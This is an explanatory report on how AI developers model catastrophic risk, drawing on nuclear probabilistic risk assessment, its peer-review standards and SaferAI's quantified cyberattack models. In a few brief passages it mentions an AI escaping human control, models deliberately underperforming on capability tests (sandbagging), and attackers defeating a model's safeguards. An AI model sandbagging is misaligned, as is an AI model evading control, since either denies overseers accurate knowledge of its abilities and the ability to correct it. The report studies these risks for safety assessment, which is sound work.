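# Documentation, completeness and peer review requirements for AI developers' catastrophic-risk models

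## What a catastrophic-risk model contains

A risk model is an explicit account of how harm could occur, with a judgement of its likelihood and severity. Engineers have long built such models for nuclear power stations and aircraft. Developers of advanced artificial intelligence (AI) now build them for the worst harms their systems might cause or make easier, such as an epidemic started by a terrorist with AI help, an attack on a power grid, or an AI system escaping human control. They publish their conclusions, sometimes as a short statement that the risk is "very low". How much trust such a statement deserves depends on the risk model behind it, and developers, regulators and researchers still disagree about what the model has to contain.

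Here, an AI model is the trained system, such as the one behind a chatbot, and a risk model is the assessment of what could go wrong because that system exists.

### Three questions

The usual starting point is a definition by two American consultants who worked on nuclear safety. Kaplan and Garrick (1981), in *On The Quantitative Definition of Risk*, treat a risk analysis as the answer to three questions. What can happen? How likely is it? If it does happen, what are the consequences? An analyst answers by making a list. Each line holds a scenario *s*, its probability *p* and a measure *x* of the damage it would do, and the risk *R* is the whole list of these triplets:

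R = {(s₁, p₁, x₁), (s₂, p₂, x₂), …, (sₙ, pₙ, xₙ)}

TU Delft's *Definition of Risk*, a page in an engineering textbook, gives a shorter definition that is in common use. It defines risk as the probability of an undesired event multiplied by its consequences, expressed in euros per year. Kaplan and Garrick call this misleading, and their criticism is reasonable for catastrophes. A fraud that costs $1 million and happens a hundred times a year has an expected cost of $100 million a year, and so does a disaster that costs $100 billion and happens once in a thousand years. An insurer can't budget for the disaster in anything like the way it can for the fraud. The list of triplets shows this difference, which is lost when probability and consequences are multiplied.

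They also distinguish risk from hazard, which is a source of danger. The ocean is a hazard, and crossing it carries a great risk in a rowboat but a small one on the *Queen Elizabeth*. With AI, the hazard is often a capability, such as skill at finding flaws in software. The risk also depends on who wants to use that capability, against whom, and what defences they would face.

Touzet, Papadatos and colleagues (2025), most of them at the research group SaferAI, apply this idea to AI in *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management*. They define risk modelling as scenario building combined with risk estimation. Scenario building lays out the chain from a hazard to a harm, including the event that starts it, the conditions that must already hold, the human actions and system failures along the way, the safeguards that might stop it, and the final damage. Engineers have standard diagrams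 for such chains, called fault trees and event trees. Risk estimation then attaches a likelihood and a severity, which can be expressed as ratings or verbal categories where the data don't support precise numbers. Touzet and colleagues insist on both parts because decision-makers need estimates to weigh one danger against another, and estimates made without scenarios cover whatever was easy to measure.

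### A worked example

*A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (Murray, Barrett and colleagues, 2025), also from SaferAI, splits the risk of deliberate misuse into four factors: the number of attackers, the attempts each one makes in a year, the chance that an attempt succeeds, and the damage from each success. In an invented example, the attackers could be 100 criminal groups that break into company networks and demand money.

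| | Without AI | With AI |
|---|---|---|
| Criminal groups | 100 | 100 |
| Attempts per group per year | 2 | 4 |
| Chance that an attempt succeeds | 1% | 2% |
| Expected successes per year | 2 | 8 |
| Damage per success | $50 million | $50 million |
| Expected damage per year | $100 million | $400 million |

Doubling two of the factors produces a fourfold rise because the factors multiply. The success rate is also a product, because an attack succeeds only if every step works. If an attack has four steps, and each works about 32% of the time once the one before it has worked, the whole attack works about 1% of the time. Help that raises each step's rate to about 38% would double the attack's success rate to about 2%.

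The $100 million is an average over many imagined years, and a reader who follows Kaplan and Garrick would also want to see the spread. If the attempts are independent and every success costs exactly $50 million, the chance of a year with at least $250 million in damage is about 5% without AI and about 90% with it. AI therefore multiplies the average by four but the chance of such a year by about seventeen, and publishing only the averages would leave out this larger increase.

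The arithmetic is easy, but the result depends on assumptions, starting with what the column headings "without AI" and "with AI" mean. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025) applied the method to nine kinds of cyberattack. It defined "without AI" as a world in which any AI the attackers have can't do even the easiest of the test tasks used in the study. For "with AI", it assumed that attackers get full use of the system's dangerous abilities, either by defeating its safeguards or by altering a system that anyone can download. A developer who trusts its safeguards would make a different assumption and get a smaller number, and a reader who sees only the total could not tell which assumption was used.

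The table also holds the number of groups at 100. But if break-ins start working twice as often, more people will presumably try them, and with 150 groups the $400 million becomes $600 million. Murray and colleagues acknowledge that their methodology paper leaves out this link. The example treats the groups' chances of success as independent. One software update might block every group at once, or one newly found flaw might let them all in, and either would make extreme years more common even if the average stayed the same. The loss is a flat $50 million, but a few enormous losses may account for most of the damage. Murray and colleagues say that their method probably understates total risk in that case, and they advise modelling the extreme cases separately. The example also assumes that defenders don't change, although they can use AI too, and it counts losses from any other route to the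 money as zero.

### Where capability tests fit

Developers have far more evidence about some of these inputs than about others. They routinely test AI models on benchmarks, which are fixed sets of scored tasks. The cyber study by Murray and colleagues, for example, uses Cybench, a set of 40 hacking exercises of the kind that human teams compete on. If an AI model solves 60% of them, nobody can convert that score into dollars of harm, or into the probability of an event outside the test, without knowing how many groups would use the AI model, how often, and against what defences. Touzet and colleagues describe a capability score as an input to a risk model, whose output should be a statement about likelihood and harm.

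Getting from one to the other takes judgement. In the method of Murray and colleagues, specialists look at a test task and imagine an AI model that can reliably do that task but nothing harder. They then estimate, say, the chance that a criminal gang with full access to that model could write a certain type of malicious software. That estimate goes in the table's row for success rates. They estimate the attempts and the damage in the same way.

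A company can compare an estimated risk with a risk limit, but it can't do that with a bare score. *A Frontier AI Risk Management Framework* (Campos, Papadatos and colleagues, 2025) gives a hypothetical rule: if an AI model reaches 60% on Cybench, the developer must protect it to a stated level of security, to keep the yearly chance of $500 million in damage below 1%. The developer can measure the score and the level of security, but it needs a risk model to determine whether that security keeps the chance below 1% at that score.

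Test scores can also be wrong, usually too low. The testers may not have tried hard enough to bring out what the AI model can do, or the AI model may have underperformed on purpose, which researchers call sandbagging. Murray and colleagues point out that such an error would lower the risk estimate in every scenario at once. They expect that if a risk model included the probability of this error, it would outweigh every other number in the model.

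### What can be wrong with the answer

The NRC, the American nuclear regulator, names three types of uncertainty that come from gaps in an analyst's knowledge: parameter, model and completeness uncertainty. The $400 million figure has all three.

Parameter uncertainty is uncertainty about the numbers. Perhaps the success rate with AI is 3% and not 2%, which would make the total $600 million. This is the easiest kind of uncertainty to show, because an analyst can replace a single figure with a range and see how far the total moves. The ranges can be very wide. Murray and colleagues report that the nine cybersecurity specialists who gave estimates for one scenario in the cyber study disagreed much more about quantities, such as the number of attackers or the damage, than about probabilities. That may only be because a probability can't go above 1, but three of the four factors in the worked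 example are quantities. Murray and colleagues recommend against using their exact figures for decisions at this stage.

Model uncertainty is uncertainty about structure, meaning how the analyst has combined the numbers. For example, the analyst may not know whether the number of groups should rise with the success rate, or whether attempts fail independently. A wide range around each input doesn't settle these questions, because every value in the range passes through the same formula, which may be wrong. The simulations in the methodology paper draw thousands of values for each input and run all of them through one fixed structure.

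Completeness uncertainty is uncertainty about what the analyst left out. The example includes criminals but omits disgruntled employees, hostile states and AI systems acting without anyone's instructions. Kaplan and Garrick tell the story of a man who had a rattlesnake put in his mailbox. If anyone had asked him whether it was risky to reach in for his letters, he would have said of course not. That answer would have been sensible given what he knew, and more care over the risks he knew about would not have improved it.

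### Why AI is a hard case

Every industry faces these uncertainties, but AI developers have less evidence to reduce them, partly because there is no record of AI catastrophes to count. Kaplan and Garrick distinguish a frequency, which is the measurable result of repeated trials, from a probability, which is a number expressing someone's state of knowledge. An insurer pricing car accidents has frequencies, but someone estimating the chance of an AI-assisted epidemic has only a degree of belief and must defend it with reasons. Murray and colleagues observe that the lack of biological attacks in recent years sets an upper limit on how common they can be. However, that limit is based on a period before attackers had the AI model in question.

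Developers also cannot identify an AI model's dangers from its design. Power station engineers choose each pump and valve and know its purpose, but an AI model gets its internal structure from an automatic process that adjusts billions of numbers to fit data. Touzet and colleagues stress that developers have no blueprint of the resulting logic. Developers learn what the model does by testing it, and good behaviour in a laboratory is weak evidence of how it will behave elsewhere.

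Meanwhile, the AI models being assessed keep changing. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic released in February 2025, solved about a fifth of the Cybench tasks. By October of that year, when Murray and colleagues ran their last simulations, its successor Claude Sonnet 4.5 solved more than half. An estimate based on Claude 3.7 Sonnet's score would have been out of date before most outside experts could have finished reviewing it.

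### Four requirements

An adequate risk model has to meet four requirements, and each of them guards against a different failure.

Documentation means that the developer writes down the scenarios, the numbers, the source of each number and the reasoning that connects them, in enough detail for an outsider to check the conclusion by redoing the work. Kaplan and Garrick hold that two rational people with identical evidence must reach the same assessment of a risk. If that is even roughly right, people who disagree about whether a risk is "very low" should be able to trace their disagreement to a particular piece of evidence or step in the reasoning, provided these have been written down. Campos and colleagues ask for a record of the methods, the experts involved and the scenarios, and for a written justification whenever a developer decides that a known risk doesn't apply.

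A risk model's completeness is the degree to which it includes the scenarios that matter to its conclusion. A scenario left out is in effect counted as zero risk, with no sign in the result that it is missing. Campos and colleagues give an example from biology. A developer might focus on the dangerous knowledge that an AI model picks up in training, and overlook that a model able to read very long documents can pick up the same knowledge from whatever a user gives it.

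Validation means testing the risk model's structure and estimates against evidence not used to build it. Without it, a developer can keep believing plausible but wrong numbers. The worked example predicts that successful attacks will rise from two a year to eight. If the criminals have had the AI for several years and investigators still count two a year, the table needs correcting. Agreement between two methods is a weaker check because both could be wrong, as Murray and colleagues acknowledge.

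The last requirement is independent review of the risk model by people outside the developer. The developer's finances and release date depend on the result, and its staff may share assumptions they no longer notice. Campos and colleagues warn that risk management without regular independent checks can quickly become "purely performative". But reviewers can only examine what the developer lets them see, so a review is of little use if the documentation lacks detail.

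## How nuclear regulation decides whether a risk model is good enough

American nuclear regulators have worked for half a century on when to trust a risk model, and people who want strict standards for AI developers usually start from their rules. Those rules grew out of the US government's embarrassment over a large study. In 1975 the government relied on the study to announce that the risk from nuclear power stations was "very low" compared with other risks, but a little over three years later it withdrew part of its support for the study.

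### The Reactor Safety Study

The Atomic Energy Commission (AEC), which then regulated nuclear power, began the *Reactor Safety Study* in 1972. It wanted a basis for advising Congress on whether to extend or change the Price-Anderson Act, which limits what the industry must pay after an accident. Norman Rasmussen, a professor at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, led the work. The newly founded Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) had taken over the AEC's regulatory duties by the time it published the study in 1975. Engineers usually call the study WASH-1400, after its document number.

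There had been too few meltdowns for Rasmussen's team to estimate their frequency by counting, so they broke each possible accident down into smaller failures, such as a pump that doesn't start, for which they had some records. They then combined these failures using two kinds of diagram. An event tree starts with something like a broken pipe and runs forward in time, splitting at each safety system into one branch for success and one for failure, until every path ends in a safe reactor or a damaged one. A fault tree runs backwards from a single failure. The analyst writes "no cooling water" at the top and lists below it the broken parts and human errors that could cause it, joined by "and" where several must coincide and by "or" where any one is enough.

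In a hypothetical plant, a certain pipe breaks once in 1,000 years. Either of two pumps can replace the lost water, and each fails to start 1 time in 100. If the pumps fail independently, both fail in 1 pipe break out of 10,000, and the reactor loses its cooling once in 10 million years. If both pumps also depend on the same power supply, which fails 1 time in 1,000, the chance of losing both rises to about 11 in 10,000. Engineers call the loss of both pumps to a shared fault a common-cause failure. An analyst who overlooks the shared supply gets an estimate that looks just as precise but understates the accident's frequency by a factor of about eleven.

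The most useful finding of WASH-1400 was that smaller leaks, routine disturbances and human mistakes contributed more to the total risk than the sudden break of the largest cooling pipe, the one accident regulators had concentrated on. These smaller failures contributed more because they happen far more often and can combine.

The NRC publicised a different result. According to its press release, nuclear plants were about 10,000 times less likely to produce fatal accidents than other human activities, and someone living near a plant had a one in five billion chance per year of dying in a reactor accident.

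### What the Lewis committee found

Morris Udall, who chaired the House committee that dealt with nuclear power, wrote to the NRC with misgivings about the study, especially its Executive Summary. In July 1977 the NRC appointed a review group under Harold Lewis of the University of California, Santa Barbara, which reported in September 1978. NRC chairman Hendrie (1979) sent Congress a policy statement in which the NRC listed the group's criticisms and accepted its findings.

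Lewis and his colleagues could not tell whether the accident probabilities were too high or too low, but they concluded that Rasmussen's team had greatly understated the uncertainty. The team often had too little data, it could not quantify common-cause failures, and some of its statistical methods were questionable.

Harold Lewis's review group called the Executive Summary of the Reactor Safety Study a poor description of the full report. It understated the consequences of accidents and the uncertainty of the estimates, which left readers more confident than the analysis justified. Lewis told the NRC that the summary was written as a public statement that reactors were safe.

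The peer review had also gone badly. Lewis's group found that the study's staff had ignored or evaded some cogent criticisms, although the NRC had boasted of receiving more than 1,800 pages of comments and considering all of them carefully. The group also found WASH-1400 so unclear that outsiders struggled to follow its reasoning, and many attempts at responsible review failed as a result.

The NRC withdrew its endorsement of the Executive Summary and said it no longer considered the overall risk figure reliable. It told staff to send out the study only with the Lewis report. But it kept the method, and staff could still use the estimates to compare designs or rank accident sequences, provided the estimates weren't the main basis for a decision. When comparing nuclear with other risks, staff also had to point out how hard it is to place high confidence in estimates far below anything experience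 can confirm, a warning that applies to any catastrophe that has never happened.

Lewis said on The MacNeil/Lehrer Report's *Nuclear Reactors*, a television broadcast, that his group had recommended much wider use of risk modelling, to direct research and regulation towards a reactor's real weaknesses. Some specialists thought his group had judged WASH-1400's numbers too harshly. *Comparison of the EPRI and Lewis Committee Review of the Reactor Safety Study* argues that WASH-1400 understated the risk by a factor of less than four at worst, and probably overstated it. Even if so, the complaint that the error ranges were too narrow could still hold, since a range is too narrow whether the true value lies above or below it.

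Ten weeks after the NRC's statement, on 28 March 1979, a valve stuck open at the Three Mile Island plant in Pennsylvania and let cooling water escape. The operators misread their instruments and cut back the emergency supply, and about half the reactor core melted. Rasmussen's team had ranked this kind of accident, a small leak made worse by human error, as a greater risk than a large pipe break. One accident can't confirm a table of probabilities, and this one didn't make the study's overall figure more credible, but it did suggest that the team had focused on the right kinds of accident. Two NRC directors later called WASH-1400 a "watershed event" in the foreword to the NRC's history of the study. In 1995 the agency adopted a policy of using probabilistic risk assessment (PRA) in all its regulatory work, as far as methods and data allow.

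### The standard

As PRA came into wider use, someone had to decide which PRAs were good enough. Four organisations now share that job. The American Society of Mechanical Engineers (ASME) and the American Nuclear Society (ANS) publish a standard listing what a PRA must contain. The Nuclear Energy Institute (NEI), the industry's policy organisation, writes the procedure experts use to check a PRA against the standard. The NRC's *Acceptability of Probabilistic Risk Assessment Results for Risk-Informed Activities* (2020), known as Regulatory Guide 1.200, Revision 3, explains how the NRC treats the result. The guide endorses the 2009 edition of the standard, with some exceptions and clarifications, and the 2019 revision of the NEI procedure, NEI 17-07.

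The main quantity is the core damage frequency, the sum of the yearly frequencies of all accidents that would severely damage the fuel. Analysts also estimate how often an accident would release a large amount of radioactivity before the emergency services could protect people nearby. The core damage estimate has seven technical elements, and a probabilistic risk assessment (PRA) that lacks one of them counts as incomplete.

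| Technical element | What the analysts must establish |
|---|---|
| Initiating events | What could disturb the plant, such as a broken pipe |
| Success criteria | The least that must work to protect the core, such as one pump out of two |
| Accident sequences | The paths from the disturbance to safety or to core damage |
| Systems | The combinations of failures that would disable each safety system |
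| Parameter estimation | How often each event and failure occurs, and how uncertain that is |
| Human reliability | The mistakes that staff could make before or during an accident, and their probability |
| Quantification | The total core damage frequency |

Analysts repeat the work for fires, floods, earthquakes and high winds, and for periods when the reactor is shut down, if the PRA's scope extends that far. They use a longer list of hazards to check for any they may have missed. The NRC leaves sabotage and other malicious acts out of the human failures that analysts must consider. This exclusion matters a great deal to anyone who wants to copy the system for AI, because several of the worst AI scenarios begin with a person who intends harm.

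Each technical element has a few high-level requirements, which state in general terms what the analysts must achieve. Each high-level requirement has supporting requirements, which state the specific things analysts must do. Reviewers judge whether a PRA meets a high-level requirement by whether it meets the supporting ones. The standard covers what an acceptable PRA includes and mostly lets analysts choose their methods.

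A PRA can also meet a requirement more or less thoroughly. The standard's capability categories grade this by how detailed the analysis is, how much it uses information from the plant itself rather than from plants in general, and how realistic it is. Category I is the minimum. Category II represents current good practice, and the NRC expects it to be enough for most purposes. A PRA can reach different categories on different requirements.

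### Good enough for what?

The NRC judges whether a PRA is good enough for the decision that a utility wants to base on it, and doesn't certify PRAs as good in general. The guide gives an example in which good practice isn't enough. Analysts normally leave pipe failures out of a plant's basic PRA, and for many decisions this makes no difference. But a utility that wants to change how it inspects its pipes needs a PRA that includes these failures, even if its existing one meets Category II throughout.

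A utility that wants to test a pump less often, for example, has to identify the equipment and staff actions the change affects, trace those effects through the PRA, and name the results it will compare with the NRC's acceptance guidelines. Only the parts of the PRA that produce those results have to meet the standard. If the PRA leaves out a relevant hazard, such as earthquakes, the utility may limit the change to equipment the PRA covers, add other protections, or use a simple worst-case calculation to show that the missing risk is unlikely to exceed a certain value. The NRC still wants a full quantitative assessment of any contributor to risk that the utility can't show is insignificant for the decision.

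The utility must also account for the assumptions in its risk model. Where specialists have no agreed way to model something, the analysts have to choose an approach, and the NRC calls the uncertainty "key" if a different choice would change the model's results enough to influence the decision. Analysts test these assumptions one at a time and in logical combinations, because two assumptions that each have little effect may have a significant effect when combined.

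In return, the utility gets a quicker decision. If qualified reviewers have checked the PRA against the standard, NRC staff don't repeat an in-depth review. They focus on the key assumptions and any concerns the reviewers raised. A regulatory guide describes one acceptable route, and a utility can take another if it persuades the NRC that the result is just as sound. However, the NRC requires operators of plants licensed under its newer combined procedure to have a PRA and keep it up to date.

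### The reviewers

The regulator therefore relies on the peer review for much of what it would otherwise check itself. The plant's owner requests the review, gathers the documents and assesses its own PRA beforehand. A team of engineers then studies the documents and walks through the plant to check that the PRA describes it accurately. They assess whether the analysts chose suitable methods and applied them correctly, whether the assumptions are reasonable, and whether the results resemble those for similar plants. They also examine the owner's procedure for updating the PRA.

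Under the NRC's independence rule, reviewers may not judge any part of a PRA that they or their current immediate supervisor produced or supervised. The rule doesn't stop them from working for another power company. In a draft of its procedure sent to the NRC in December 2018, NEI counted the exchange of experience between the plant's staff and visiting utility staff as a benefit. Using reviewers from other utilities brings in people who know how reactors run, but they may share the industry's habits of thought, and the people they are judging may one day review their PRAs.

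The expertise requirements are stricter. Each reviewer must have done the type of analysis they are reviewing, not just reviewed it before. Each must also know the plant's design and the review process, and together the reviewers must cover every technical element.

NRC staff and NEI have disagreed about how much a team has to read. The standard allows reviewers to skip some aspects of a PRA as long as they see enough to agree on its adequacy. NRC staff objected to similar language in NEI's draft because they understood that teams looked at every supporting requirement. NEI then wrote that in a full review the team must either examine each requirement or record why it doesn't apply. Elsewhere in the draft, NEI said it still hoped for greater consistency between reviews. An NRC commenter wrote in the margin that if this was still the position after almost 20 years, the industry was "perhaps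 doing something fundamentally wrong". In August 2019 NEI sent the NRC a nearly final version with a list of staff comments that it had not adopted as written. The NRC endorsed the finished procedure in full the next year.

### One requirement from start to finish

Reviewers record what they notice as "facts and observations" and grade each one. A finding is a problem the owner must address for the PRA to be technically sound, a suggestion is a desirable improvement, and a best practice is something other plants might copy.

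An invented example shows how a finding arises and what happens to it. Analysts must estimate failure rates consistently with "component boundaries", which means that a part must include the same equipment in the fault tree as in the failure records. Suppose a plant has two identical pumps. Its records show 2 pump failures per 1,000 starts and list circuit breaker failures separately, at 1 per 1,000. The analyst's fault tree has a single box, "pump fails to start", that covers both the pump and its breaker, but the analyst gives it a rate of 2 per 1,000 instead of about 3. If the pumps fail independently, the PRA puts the chance of both failing at 4 in a million instead of about 9 in a million, an understatement of more than half.

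When a reviewer finds that a component's boundary in a probabilistic risk assessment (PRA) doesn't match the records, the review team has to find out whether the analyst made one mistake or never defined component boundaries. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) uses component boundaries as its example of this difference. If most of the components are right and the mistake is isolated, the PRA still meets the requirement, but its owner must correct the mistake or show that it doesn't affect the decision at hand. If the analysts defined no boundaries, the PRA fails the supporting requirement and may also fail the high-level requirement above it. The team records a finding in its report and explains why it matters.

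In the second case, the owner's analysts define every boundary, match each one with the records, recalculate the core damage frequency and document the changes. The owner can then ask a separate group of qualified experts to check whether the correction solves the whole problem, not just the pump that the reviewer picked. If they agree that it does, they close the finding and record why. NRC staff can then rely on the closure, though they may observe the closing review or audit its report.

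If the owner's analysts fix the problem with a method they haven't used in that PRA before, the NRC counts the change as an upgrade, and the new part needs its own peer review. The owner could also leave the finding open, since the standard doesn't require owners to close findings before using a PRA. For each application, the owner would then have to explain why the problem doesn't affect the decision or, if it does, change the PRA first.

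The NRC did not accept a formal procedure for closing reviewers' findings until May 2017, 42 years after WASH-1400. For most of that time, reviewers could identify a fault, but there was no agreed way to establish that the owner had fixed it. In 2014 an NRC working group described owners' responses that failed to set out the finding fully, dealt with only part of it, or only recorded that the owner disagreed with the reviewers. The NRC and the industry then spent several years negotiating a remedy. In January 2016 the NRC agreed to a "hybrid" approach that an industry working group had recommended, but later that year it complained that NEI had dropped this approach and proposed independent assessment instead. NRC staff set out the scope, team qualifications and documentation they expected of such assessments, among other things, before the agency accepted the industry's procedure.

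The rules are stricter for a newly developed method. Experts examine the method itself in detail before any plant uses it, and under NEI's procedure a method with even one open finding can't be used in PRAs that support licensing applications. An owner who can't close the finding may still ask the NRC to judge the method. Almost any method for modelling AI risk would be new in this sense.

### The checks that don't use probabilities

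Even a fully reviewed PRA doesn't settle a licensing question alone. The NRC had regulated reactors by deterministic analysis for years before it introduced PRA as a complement. In a deterministic analysis, engineers assume that a severe event has happened, without having to estimate how likely it is, and show that the plant survives it. For example, they assume that the largest cooling pipe breaks and a piece of safety equipment also fails, then calculate whether the remaining equipment keeps the fuel below a fixed temperature limit.

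This protects the public against errors in the probabilities, which is valuable if, as Lewis's group found, nobody can say how large those errors are. But it covers only the events on the list. A plant can pass every prescribed test and still be vulnerable to a stuck valve combined with a confused operator. Analysts use PRA to find such combinations, but its results depend on numbers that may be wrong. NRC decision-makers therefore weigh the two together, and also consider whether the plant has several independent layers of protection, so that they don't accept the loss of a barrier because of an optimistic core damage frequency.

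Touzet and colleagues found both kinds of analysis in nuclear power, aviation, cybersecurity, finance and submarine operations, and they want AI developers to combine them too. But developers have no blueprint of an AI model's logic, so they can't yet offer firm guarantees about its behaviour. Touzet and colleagues therefore call for research into AI systems that can be proved safe. Until that research succeeds, an AI developer that adopted PRA from the nuclear industry would have only PRA, which the NRC has declined to rely on alone.

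### What the system takes for granted

Nuclear PRA depends on conditions that took decades to create, and the most basic is a plant that stays much the same. Reviewers can walk through a plant and compare it with the documents, and most of what they see will still be there years later. Owners have rules for revising the PRA when they change a plant, but they rarely replace the whole reactor, whereas AI developers replace their leading models within months.

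Analysts also need failure data. They combine a plant's own history with records from the rest of the industry, where hundreds of similar pumps and valves have run for years. New reactors that use a coolant other than ordinary water lack this advantage, and the guidance for them is less settled as a result. They have a separate standard, issued in 2021, which the NRC's *Endorsement of ASME/ANS RA-S-1.4 Probabilistic Risk Assessment Standard* accepted for trial use in March 2022. The trial period ended in May 2024. In August 2026 the agency reissued the guide with minimal changes, again on a trial basis, as *Acceptability of Probabilistic Risk Assessment Results for Non-Light Water Reactor Risk-Informed Activities* (2026). The regulator with the most experience of PRA therefore still has only provisional guidance for unfamiliar reactors, even though engineers chose the pumps and pipes in them.

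Utilities pay for PRAs and open them to reviewers partly because they want permissions that only the NRC can grant, and the NRC can refuse. A company that publishes a risk model voluntarily has weaker reasons to invite criticism, and nobody has to act on the findings. In May 2025 President Trump signed Executive Order 14300, which directs the NRC to revise its regulations and guidance wholesale by November 2026 and sets deadlines for licensing decisions. In November 2025 the NRC's web page *Risk-Informed Activities Technical Guidance Program* still listed Revision 3 of Regulatory Guide 1.200. Faster licensing could make the NRC rely more on peer review, mainly because it saves staff time.

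Peer reviewers must have practised the kind of analysis they judge. The nuclear industry can meet this rule because every American plant has had a PRA and a peer review. In a new field, few people have that experience, and most of them built the risk models under review or work for the companies that did. The NRC faces a small version of this problem with unusual hazards. It advises especially extensive peer review for these hazards because analysts have so little experience of modelling them, but the reviewers have little experience of this either.

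## The case for quantified models of AI risk

The NRC kept using probabilities after it withdrew part of its support for WASH-1400, and nuclear risk models improved through decades of criticism. Researchers at SaferAI think AI developers should start the same process now by estimating how much harm their AI models are likely to cause, even though they know the numbers will be rough. The researchers built nine risk models of AI-assisted cyberattacks to show what such estimates could look like.

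Most developers currently follow if-then rules. If tests show that an AI model has a certain dangerous capability, the developer adds specified safeguards. Murray and colleagues object that nobody measures the risk itself, so nobody can say how much the safeguards reduce it or whether that is enough. The rules can also be vague. For example, OpenAI set one threshold at "meaningful counterfactual assistance" to novices trying to create known biological or chemical threats. Two honest people could read the same test results and disagree about whether the assistance was meaningful, and a company in a hurry to release a model could interpret them in its own favour.

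### What numbers would add

One reason to use numbers is to expose assumptions. Two specialists who both call a risk "low" may mean different things. If one gives an attack step a 2% chance of success and the other gives it 10%, they at least know where they disagree. Murray and colleagues published figures they consider very uncertain partly so that other experts could find such disagreements. Wisakanto, Rogero and colleagues (2025) complain in *Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI* that assessments of AI models often leave their main assumptions unstated, which makes it impossible to verify what the safety claims cover.

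Numbers would also let a regulator set limits in terms of harm. Some aviation rules require the chance of catastrophic failure to be below one in a billion per flight hour. A comparable rule for AI might cap the yearly chance that an AI model contributes to a certain number of deaths or dollars of damage. Legislators could weigh that limit against the technology's benefits and the risks they accept from other industries.

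Third, a model built from steps shows where the risk comes from. *Mapping AI Benchmark Data to Quantitative Risk Estimates Through Expert Elicitation* (2025) gives the example of lateral movement, in which an intruder who has broken into one part of a system works through the rest of it. If AI raises attackers' success rate at this step from 5% to 50%, their overall success rate goes up tenfold. If AI raises another step from 90% to 99%, the overall rate goes up by only a tenth. A developer that knows this can first test whether its AI helps with lateral movement and put its strongest safeguards there.

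Finally, analysts can attach a range to a number. Touzet and colleagues use the risk analyst Elisabeth Paté-Cornell's scale, which runs from level 0, where the analyst has only identified a hazard, to level 5. At level 1 the analyst works out the worst case, and at level 3 gives a single best estimate. At level 4 the analyst draws a curve showing the probability of each amount of damage, and at level 5 draws several such curves to show how far the experts or data sources disagree. A reader who is told only that a risk is "very low" can't tell which level the analysis reached.

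Touzet and colleagues argue that a wrong number is easier to find and correct than a wrong verbal rating. They don't claim that numbers are more accurate, and they warn that people give too much weight to figures that look precise, as the NRC's press office did in 1975 with its figure of one chance in five billion.

### Who would do what

Touzet and colleagues offer one option for building this into regulation. Regulators would require developers to model the risks of their systems, and independent experts would audit the results. The regulator would then compare the estimated risk with a limit set in advance and decide whether the developer may release the AI model. Developers would still do the analysis, since they know their systems best, but they would no longer choose the limit or judge whether they had met it. Touzet and colleagues leave politicians to decide how much risk society should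 tolerate, whether to publish the results, and whether AI needs an international standards body like the one for civil aviation.

Regulators already impose similar rules on banks, requiring them to estimate their risks. A common measure is value at risk, the loss that a portfolio should stay within on, say, 95% of days. A bank can check that estimate quickly, because losses should exceed it on about one day in twenty. The developer of an AI model that might help start an epidemic has no such daily check.

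Touzet and colleagues also found an industry that rejects part of their proposal. Under the US Navy's SUBSAFE programme, which certifies that submarines will stay watertight and can recover from flooding, engineers must support every claim with observations, measurements or tests that someone else can verify. The programme doesn't accept probabilistic estimates for certification because nobody can verify them. Submarine engineers do use such estimates to study new hazards, such as fires in lithium-ion batteries, and to improve designs. AI, like these batteries, has little history to draw on. SUBSAFE is therefore a good precedent for using probabilities to understand AI risk, but not for granting permission based on them.

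### Nine cyberattacks

SaferAI began with cyberattacks because AI already makes them worse and because the security industry is used to expressing losses in dollars. Murray and colleagues sorted possible attacks by attacker, target and method. They ranked attackers from 1 (amateurs) to 5 (the most important operations of the most capable states). They then removed near-duplicates, attacks in which they expected AI to make little difference, and unrealistic combinations such as hobbyists sabotaging a power station. They favoured the remaining attacks that have been common in the past.

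| Attacker level | Target | Attack |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Organisations with money or valuable data | Deceptive emails, including fake business messages |
| 2 | The same | Data theft and extortion with bought passwords |
| 2 | The same | Phishing and software that steals passwords |
| 3 | The same | Flooding a service with traffic until it fails |
| 3 | Small companies | Ransomware |
| 3 | Large companies | Ransomware |
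| 4 | Small infrastructure sites | Sabotage of industrial controls |
| 4 | Large infrastructure sites | Sabotage of industrial controls |
| 5 | Government, defence and communications | Espionage with malware that changes its form |

Murray and colleagues paired the two ransomware scenarios, and also the two sabotage scenarios, to see whether AI lets the same attackers take on larger and better-defended victims.

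Each risk model has the four factors from the worked example: attackers, attempts, success and damage. To estimate success, Murray and colleagues divided each attack into steps using MITRE ATT&CK, a public catalogue of what intruders do, which lists 14 "tactics" such as getting in, moving between machines and stealing data. They kept a tactic only if failing at it would make the attack fail. They decided against mapping the possible routes through one typical company network because a single network can't represent the variety of real ones, and experts would have had to estimate far too many probabilities.

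An attacker can carry out some tactics with any of several techniques, and the chance of success depends on how these combine. Suppose two independent techniques each work 30% of the time. An attacker who needs both succeeds 9% of the time, one who can try both and needs only one succeeds 51% of the time, and one who must pick a single technique succeeds 30% of the time. Murray and colleagues chose among these three rules case by case. They treated every step as a complete success or a complete failure, so their model leaves out partial successes, such as stealing half the files.

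For the baseline without AI, the researchers took figures from police, government agencies, security companies and the trade press, mostly covering the previous two or three years. Each baseline had one specialist reviewer, whose corrections they usually accepted. They argue that AI gave attackers little help in those years, since GPT-4o could solve only 12.5% of the Cybench tasks in May 2024. If criminals were already getting some benefit, the baseline is too high and the estimated effect of AI is too small.

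### From test scores to dollars

Murray and colleagues then needed a measure of AI ability to link to these factors. They considered about two dozen cybersecurity benchmarks and rejected most, often because the questions were multiple choice or another AI model marked the answers. They chose Cybench and BountyBench, the latter a set of 40 real software flaws for which companies had paid rewards. They used the hardest task an AI model can do as the measure of its overall ability, so they had to rank the tasks by difficulty. For Cybench they used the fastest human team's time, although a task can take a long time because it is tedious. BountyBench had no reliable measure of difficulty, so they had a language model rank the tasks in four ways, merged the lists, and asked a specialist to check part of the result.

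Neither benchmark tests the ability to deceive people, although two of the nine scenarios depend on it. Murray and colleagues assume that hacking scores still give some indication of how well an AI model would perform the steps that involve deception. This assumption is weak because a model could write a convincing email impersonating a company's finance director long before it could find a flaw in that company's software.

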